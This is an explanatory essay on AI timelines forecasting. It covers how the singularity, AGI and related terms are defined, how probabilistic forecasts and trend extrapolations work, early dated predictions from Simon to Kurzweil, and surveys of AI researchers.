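# Forecasting when AI will surpass human intelligence: expert judgement and measured trends

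## What a forecast of machines surpassing humans must specify

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence, now called AI timelines, go back to the 1950s. They rest on expert opinion and on measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used in AI systems or in the length of the tasks those systems can finish. The predicted dates range from 2027 into the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by staff, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to people using the same name for different things. According to the review, plenty of real disagreement remains, even among people with similar training who look at the same data. When two forecasts give different dates, nobody can tell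 whether the forecasters really disagree until both forecasts are specific.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, writes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it believes AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon". The post also includes a more specific forecast, which attaches probabilities to dates. In it, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so the two statements describe only loosely matching events.

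The passing of a year can never count against the first statement, but it can change what someone who holds the second should believe. If 2036 goes by without transformative AI, the forecast is not refuted, since it gave that outcome a probability of almost 90%. But the chance of arrival by 2060 should then drop from 50% to 44%, because the 40 percentage points that lay between 2036 and 2060 are now 40 out of 90. The second statement also makes changes of mind visible. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, held roughly Karnofsky's view in 2021. In July 2022 he doubled his estimate of the chance of arrival by 2036 to about 20%, because AI systems had improved on two standard tests much faster than he had predicted.

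A forecast date is of little use unless the forecast also defines the event. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but too loosely for anyone to prove the prediction true or false. Redwood Research's post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the event more precisely and estimated about a 6% chance that the prediction, so defined, would come true.

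### Which event

Most of this literature builds on an argument from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The argument doesn't specify when this would happen or how fast, though Good separately guessed that the first such machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, machines could keep improving themselves without an explosion.

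The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to give "singularity" its present sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied the word to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030, and to the break in foresight that would follow: "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought this intelligence could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very intimate links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, fast progress would bring a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

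In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity", which fall mostly into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Some of the nine are close to opposites. One defines the singularity as progress in some field becoming infinite within a finite time, and another defines it as the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, when growth starts to slow.

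The terms below have these meanings from here on. HLMI and FAOL come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Technological singularity | Machine-driven progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows; some authors mean only the arrival of smarter-than-human machines |
| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI, and each round of progress comes faster than the last |
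| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI matches people across most cognitive work; the exact test varies by author |
| HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| FAOL (full automation of labour) | It becomes possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

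An intelligence explosion is a process and superintelligence is a level of ability, and either could occur without the other. AI might reach superintelligence gradually over decades, without progress ever accelerating. Or AI might greatly speed up AI research while still failing at many things people do easily.

AGI is the least clearly defined of the six. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a family of concepts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on their scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A third version, top-expert-dominating AI, has to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the coming decade and still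 give AGI dates years apart, because one uses the charter's definition and the other requires AI to match or beat top experts.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The definition of FAOL concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone employs them. The gap therefore can't be due only to the time it takes an economy to put machines to work, which is how Sarma and colleagues explain the later date. The two definitions describe similar events, so at least part of the 69-year difference must come from how the questions were worded.

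Use can lag behind ability, so it helps to distinguish three moments: when the first system with an ability exists, when people use it widely, and when the economy or the balance of power measurably changes. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

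Claims that the event has already happened need the same care. "We're now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI can now improve itself. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quoted Vinge in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, but described AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep pace. About three weeks after Clark's speech, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, so they don't think it is here yet. This doesn't contradict Clark, because his singularity requires faster science, not a machine that beats every expert.

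### How to state the date

Once the event is fixed, a forecaster can name a year and give the probability that the event happens by then, or name a probability and give the year. Both answers come from the same probability distribution. Here is an invented distribution for an unspecified milestone, as it might look at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
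|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 9% | 46% |
| 2031 | 7% | 53% |
| 2032–2040 | 22% | 75% |
| 2041–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The most likely year, the mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2031. A headline writer could honestly use either year, but "expects it in 2028" would badly mislead readers, because the forecaster sees a 75% chance that 2028 will end without the event. The forecast has no average date, because the forecaster gives some probability to the event never happening.

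The median also moves when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 2028 ends and the forecast event hasn't happened. The forecaster removes the first two rows and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%, which moves the median from 2031 to late 2035 (if the 22% is spread evenly over its nine years). A forecaster whose dates keep moving later may therefore be making excuses, or may only be making this adjustment.

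A forecaster's probability for one year doesn't determine their probabilities for other years. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works with Lifland, gave a 30% chance of human–machine parity by 2040. When Lifland later reconstructed the history of their forecasts, he could say only that this "maybe means something like" a median of 2070. Another forecaster could give the same 30% but have a median of 2050, or have no median because they think parity will probably never happen.

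In the winter of 2025–26, newspapers compared forecast dates that were different statistics. *AI 2027* had set its story around 2027, roughly its authors' modal year. When the AI Futures Project published a new model, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared that old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date is a third statistic, which can differ a good deal from the median over many simulated runs, as the group explained in its correction. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both now expected AGI later, but Kokotajlo's median had moved less than a jump from 2027 would suggest, and Lifland's had never been 2027.

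Many forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. The prediction assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Turning it into an unconditional forecast requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how likely the milestone is if one occurs. Suppose the chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. Then the unconditional chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. If a slowdown does occur, the 60% forecast can't be scored, because its condition wasn't met. This could happen to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who call for an industry-wide pause in the same post.

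### The parts of a trend forecast

So far nothing has depended on where the probabilities come from. One source is a trend, and a forecast from a trend has three parts: a quantity that someone has measured, a law for how it grows, and a threshold, the value of the quantity that counts as surpassing humans. If the quantity stands at x₀ today, doubles every d years and has to reach X, the wait is

t = d × log₂(X / x₀).

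The faster AI ability grows, the less a vague threshold for surpassing humans affects the forecast date. Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 4 and doubles every six months, and 4,000 counts as surpassing humans. The index has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or five years. If the threshold should have been ten times higher, at 40,000, the date slips by about 3.3 doubling times (log₂ 10), or a year and eight months. The delay is 3.3 doubling times whatever the index's current value and the original threshold. For a quantity that doubles every two years, the same error delays the date by more than six and a half years.

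Mistakes about growth behave differently, because they stretch or shrink the whole wait. If the doubling time is really twelve months, the five years become ten. The shape of the curve matters as well. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the index reaches 4,000 in about three and a quarter years, and 40,000 only half a year after that. (On such a curve even infinitely many doublings fit into five years, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth.)

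The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a forecast of this kind, based on revenue. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would grow 5,000-fold in six years, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only about a year and a half, to the middle of 2030. The group also worries that revenue trends change all the time, which seems the more serious problem.

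*Correction: the end of the last sentence is garbled. It should read: "and the group's other worry, that revenue trends change all the time, looks like the more serious one."*

Sometimes the threshold may not exist. The same group forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally measured progress towards it by time horizon, the length of task (timed by how long a skilled human needs) that an AI completes with a given success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that they did not know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also reported strong disagreement over which growth law the time horizon follows. They therefore came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which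 AI speeds up software engineers. Because an uplift of one means no help, they extrapolate the uplift minus one, so a rise from 1.1 to 1.2 counts as a doubling.

### Judgement and extrapolation

The other source of probabilities is expert judgement, in which someone who knows the field weighs whatever seems relevant and states a number. An expert can consider evidence that no curve captures, but outsiders can't easily find a mistake in the expert's reasoning, whereas they can check an extrapolation's data, growth law and threshold separately.

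Most forecasts combine measured trends with judgement. Vinge reasoned from a measured trend in computer hardware, but the step from fast hardware to superhuman intelligence was his own judgement. The combination is clearer in Lifland's forecasts of January 2026, because he published his adjustments to his model's estimates. He put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model's estimate. He put top-expert-dominating AI a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model made the later stages too slow by leaving out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

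## Dated predictions by individuals, and why they rested on judgement

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

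The evidence for these dates was a handful of programs. Simon and Newell's own program proved theorems, another learned to tell an O from an A, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon warned that such successes were "still very few". He gave no measurement of how fast the programs were improving and cited only "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". For his largest claim, that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds, he gave no date more precise than "a visible future".

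The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that the people who know a field best may be too excited by its advances to see how hard the rest will be. Simon, however, called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998). He added that, placed in the equivalent position today, he would make them again for the same reasons.

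For Open Philanthropy's 2016 study *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser tracked down the original texts of many early predictions. Several are vaguer or more careful than their reputation suggests. The table lists the best known, along with three later ones from 1993 and 2005.

| Who and when | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Chess champion, new theorem, admired music, psychology in the form of programs | Within ten years |
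| Simon, 1960 | Machines are capable of any work a man can do | Within twenty years |
| Good, 1962 | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |
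| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level hardware and software | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |

Only Good gave a probability, and it was a rough one. He had been more precise in 1959, when he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that people would build one within a hundred years, which he thought was "odds on". He therefore judged whether it would happen separately from when, which few later forecasters did. His predicted date also moved later, since he expected to wait 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970.

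Critics of the field often quote Simon's line from 1960 (many date it to 1965, when he reprinted it). In context, he was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant anything like HLMI. Simon may well still have meant that machines would be able to do everything, since people can have a comparative advantage in some tasks even if machines are better at all of them. But he clearly didn't expect machines to do everything more cheaply than people, which HLMI requires.

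Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may deserve a better reputation as a forecaster than he has. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article is unreliable. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot that could barely negotiate straight corridors could roam the Moon for months. Minsky later claimed to have shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that success would take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no trace of that line from before 1977. The statements Minsky certainly made are hard to score. For example, his 1961 statement that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" is too hedged to turn out false.

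Vinge gave fixed years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid the same ambiguity, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He didn't say how unlikely he thought an earlier or later date was.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people who converse with it in writing could not tell it from a person. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes him defining the singularity as a period when change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected it in 2045, when he thought new hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that nothing in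 particular should happen at a billion, and that if machines reach human level by 2029, the early 2030s should be disruptive enough. Kurzweil hasn't moved either date. The website of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives the end of this decade for AI exceeding human intelligence and 2045 for the merger of minds with machines.

A list of famous predictions makes the field look more optimistic than it was. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He guessed that this would leave about fifteen years for people and computers to work in partnership, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Most early publications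 on AI gave no timescale at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write one down.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns across many predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities.

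Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2041" would become 2030. If a predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and if several experts answered together, he used the median expert's year. Some predictions were for AI weaker or stronger than human level. He did not adjust those dates, because the list had about as many of each.

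Vague phrases were the hardest to interpret. "Within thirty years" could mean a range, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or an end date thirty years away. Armstrong read extracts from the source and decided case by case. In a post about the work, *AI timeline predictions*, he admitted that some biases "will certainly have crept in".

The resulting dates varied widely, and experts commonly disagreed by fifty years. However, predictors seemed to favour dates about two decades ahead. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive, and that current predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

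The comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was flawed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority", one of eight labels for how the predictor chose the date. A prediction that an expert had supported with an argument therefore counted as a non-expert prediction. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions and not for others. Sotala (2016), in his *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but pointed out that the claim that experts predict AI badly is still supported by the disagreement among experts, the failed predictions and the psychology of expertise.

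The groups look different after the correction. The percentages below come from Armstrong's replacement analysis. The medians are for predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI over 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
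| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Outsiders expected AI latest, and people working directly on AGI expected it about as early as futurists did. This doesn't show who was right, because AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may choose to work on it. The samples are also small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000.

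The predictions were also not independent of one another. To make its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts took the original dataset and removed duplicates, survey results, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that weren't about general AI. It then added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. Muehlhauser traced 23 of them to one series of interviews from 2011–12 and 18 to a close circle of futurists who had found each other on mailing lists in the 1990s. He thinks the searchers might have found quite different predictions if they had known different people.

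AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1985, 1995 and 2005 people made three predictions, for ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By 2012, two ten-year predictions and one twenty-year prediction have failed, but no thirty-year prediction has come due. The failed predictions therefore have shorter waits on average than the whole set, even though people predicted the same way each time. If the failed predictions and the whole set look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then recent predictors must have behaved differently from earlier ones, so the resemblance can't show that they are repeating old errors.

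AI Impacts compared how long early and late forecasters expected to wait for AI. The distribution of waits was similar for predictions made before and after 2000. But all six predictions made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. So the pioneers were more optimistic than later forecasters, though six people is a small sample.

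The clustering of predictions at around twenty years ahead still needs explaining. A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work look relevant but too distant to embarrass a predictor in mid-career. In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser suggests that the clustering comes from ignorance. When predictors see no clear path to a technology, anything under ten years feels rash, and anything over fifty feels overconfident unless they can name the obstacle.

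A reasonable person can keep predicting the same wait, so neither explanation is necessary. If the chance of arrival is 3.4% every year, the median arrival date is always twenty years away. A forecaster who repeats "twenty years" for decades may have no information, or may believe that the years so far have revealed little. The median date in the original database was 2030, so about half of its predictions can still come true on time.

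Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict exciting technologies will arrive at the end of their own lives. The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly coined the name in 2007. The idea began with Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions of uploading, the copying of a human mind onto a computer. She compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched for every predictor, but according to Kelly nobody kept the data.

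The law does not hold for predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. Chance alone could produce that share, since a ten-year window would include 20% of predictions if the gaps between AI and death were spread evenly over fifty years. If people dated AI to the end of their lives, the expected wait would also fall steeply with age, from about fifty years for a thirty-year-old to about twenty for a sixty-year-old. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and expected wait (−0.017).

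Maes may still have been right about uploading. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that wishful thinking should be strongest where the technology might save the predictor from death, and uploading would do that more directly than human-level AI. A weaker version of the law, that many people expect AI within their lifetime, is true but unremarkable, since most adults can expect to live through a twenty-year wait.

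### Why judgement stood in for measurement

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he explains that he could not make this forecast by extending a curve, the way one can forecast when the world's population will reach ten billion. He saw no way to define the vertical axis of a chart of AI ability "that wouldn't be fiercely debated between experts", having often seen one researcher call a new result huge while another called it minor.

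AI has not gained abilities in the order that children do, which makes it hard to find a scale for measuring its progress. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2013 telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats was still hard enough to be the subject of a public contest. If AI had instead passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on through the doctorate to Nobel-level research, people could have started predicting the date of the last step decades ahead.

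Some of the pioneers thought chess could serve as a scale for general intelligence. A 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, describes the pioneers' faith that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". If they had been right, the rising strength of chess programs would have been a measured trend in general intelligence, but Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else.

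The best reason for relying on judgement was the lack of a scale, but this was not a permanent obstacle. Karnofsky mentioned that AI might first do whatever a person can do in one second, then whatever takes ten seconds, and so on, though he thought this progression could be confusing to forecast from. The time horizon is a very similar scale, and forecasters now extrapolate it, at least for software work.

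Karnofsky's way around the problem was to track something that underlies AI ability, such as the size and cost of models. He compared it to heating water. Water doesn't bubble at 70°F or at 150°F, but anyone who sees the temperature rising and knows that water boils at 212°F can predict the bubbles. The difficulty with AI is knowing what model size or cost corresponds to the boiling point.

Nobody had agreed on such a threshold for AI, and few had tried to state one. Muehlhauser sketched a usable definition, in which a machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Each of these numbers is open to dispute, and by the time a machine met the standard in the last occupation, it would probably be far better than people in most of the others.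 But forecasters can still measure progress while they disagree about the threshold. They could give one date for 70% of occupations and another for 95%, and the two dates might be close together if AI capabilities were growing fast.

Modern forecasters face a further difficulty with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Once a system answers every question correctly, its score can't rise further. If that happens within a few years of the test's introduction, the series is too short to show how ability grows. This limit doesn't explain why the predictions made between 1957 and 2005 rested on judgement. Those forecasters didn't try to extrapolate test scores that then reached the maximum. Chess, the obvious series to use, has no such ceiling, since a program can keep beating stronger opponents and earlier programs.

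The lack of precedent is a more serious problem. Election forecasters can check hundreds of polls against past results, but transformative AI has never arrived before. Karnofsky argued that people can sometimes foresee unfamiliar events anyway. In January 2020 a few people extrapolated from early COVID-19 cases to overfull hospitals, climatologists project warming from emissions, and astronomers know roughly when the sun will burn out. These examples only partly support his argument, because doctors had seen epidemics before, and well-tested physics connects emissions to temperature and the sun's fuel to its lifespan. No comparable theory connects the size of an AI model to the replacement of scientists. Forecasters therefore need precedent less to extend the trend than to infer when it will lead to transformative AI, and without precedent they have to use judgement for that inference. Karnofsky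 thought this was a reason to give rough probabilities rather than ignore the possibility.

Vinge's claim that our models stop working at the singularity concerns what happens afterwards. It does not rule out predicting when the singularity will occur, and Vinge gave a date in the same essay. His argument does have some force before the event if AI begins to speed up its own development early enough to change the trend that the forecaster is extending. Vinge also expected the triggering event to be a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", which would make the exact year hard to predict, though not the decade.

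Finally, some forecasters may have been vague because a vague claim is hard to prove wrong, but this motive does not explain dated predictions well in general. When McCarthy and Minsky argued for intelligent machines at a panel in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He complained of a tendency to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. His complaint fits phrases such as "within a generation" and "a visible future". But Simon and Newell named four events that others could check, within a period when both expected to be working. Vinge fixed his years so that he could not later move them, and Kurzweil made a bet. AI Impacts sees only weak evidence that people choose distant dates to make exciting claims that are hard to verify.

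### When experts predict well

Relying on judgement is a problem because experts are poorly placed to predict when AI will arrive. According to psychological research that Armstrong and Sotala drew on, people become good at tasks that repeat, stay much the same, can be split into smaller problems and, above all, give quick feedback on mistakes. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day and can try again, but someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2015 had to wait 25 years to find out, too late to learn much from the result. Of all the conditions that favour experts, Armstrong and Sotala found that only the expectation of some errors clearly holds for predicting when AI will arrive.

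Events after 1957 fit this account. Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions and the many stalled projects of the 1960s were short enough to give researchers feedback. Muehlhauser found that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was and had become wary of promising human-level machines. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge in one narrow field.

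Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from a great deal of work and money, and people predict it fairly well, as with the release dates of video games. Insight means an unexpected new idea. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and they remarked that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will settle such problems. Forecasters can use a trend to date human-level AI if it needs only grind, but if it also needs insights, they don't know what the missing ideas are. Mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis at least know what they have to prove.

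Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many experts did not split the question into parts, build a model or make interim predictions, any of which could have made the task easier. Even when forecasters gave reasons, they may not have based their dates on them. Muehlhauser sometimes persuaded people to change their minds about part of their argument, such as how much weight past failures deserve, but their overall estimates rarely changed. He suspected that the same might be true of his own estimate.

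Muehlhauser reports that the most exhaustive review of past technology forecasts he had seen, by Carie Mullins in 2012, suggests that extrapolating measured trends is typically more accurate than expert judgement. Some forecasters of AI did extrapolate, so their dates didn't rest on opinion alone. For the years between 1971 and 1992, the database contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three projected when growing computing power would match an estimate of the human brain's. Vinge and Kurzweil also used hardware trends to date the singularity, and other writers extrapolated population or economic output.

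But none of these curves measured what machines could do. Vinge expected the software to take "lots of false starts", and so to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Forecasters had to judge how long after, and every allowance for the difficulty of software that Muehlhauser had seen seemed to rest on gut feeling. He noted in 2016 that computers had probably matched the processing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could find its own energy and work with others to build a home.

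## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

The individual predictions came from people who chose to publish them, and Muehlhauser suspected that doubters had less reason to publish. A survey can partly correct for this by asking everyone in a defined group the same question, including people who would never have named a date on their own. The answers are still judgements, but most surveys ask for probabilities, which nearly all the earlier predictors left out.

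In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. This definition is much less demanding than AI Impacts' HLMI, which covers every task. The sample leaned towards people with a special interest in AGI. Over two fifths of the replies came from the AGI conferences and only 29 from the most cited authors, whose median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

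For its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, so that nobody had to decide who counted as an expert on the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the answers of the 352 who took part. AI Impacts repeated the survey with almost identical questions in 2022 and again in 2023, when it added four more publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results.

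| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2019, between the first two of these surveys, Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers a similar question (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The responses gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, so the date had hardly moved. They also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. This group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small enough that chance could explain the change.

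Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 37 years to 24, and the expected wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) fell from 142 years to 93. Both drops were about a third. The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

Their forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or coding a payment site from scratch, would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move, but cutting a ten-year wait by a third would still have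 taken off about three years. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in 2023. Researchers now expected the distant goal sooner without expecting the steps towards it much sooner. They may have decided that fewer steps remained, or they may just have become more excited about AI in general.

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. Its summary of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In late 2025 the survey's leader, Katja Grace, was still saying the results would be out soon, so by the time they were published, they described what researchers had thought several generations of models earlier.

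### How thousands of answers become one curve

AI Impacts calculates a date such as 2047 in three steps, rather than taking it from a single researcher's answer or the median answer.

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

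The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This smooth curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and timescale. Two numbers are usually too few to match all three points exactly, so the analysts use the curve that comes closest.

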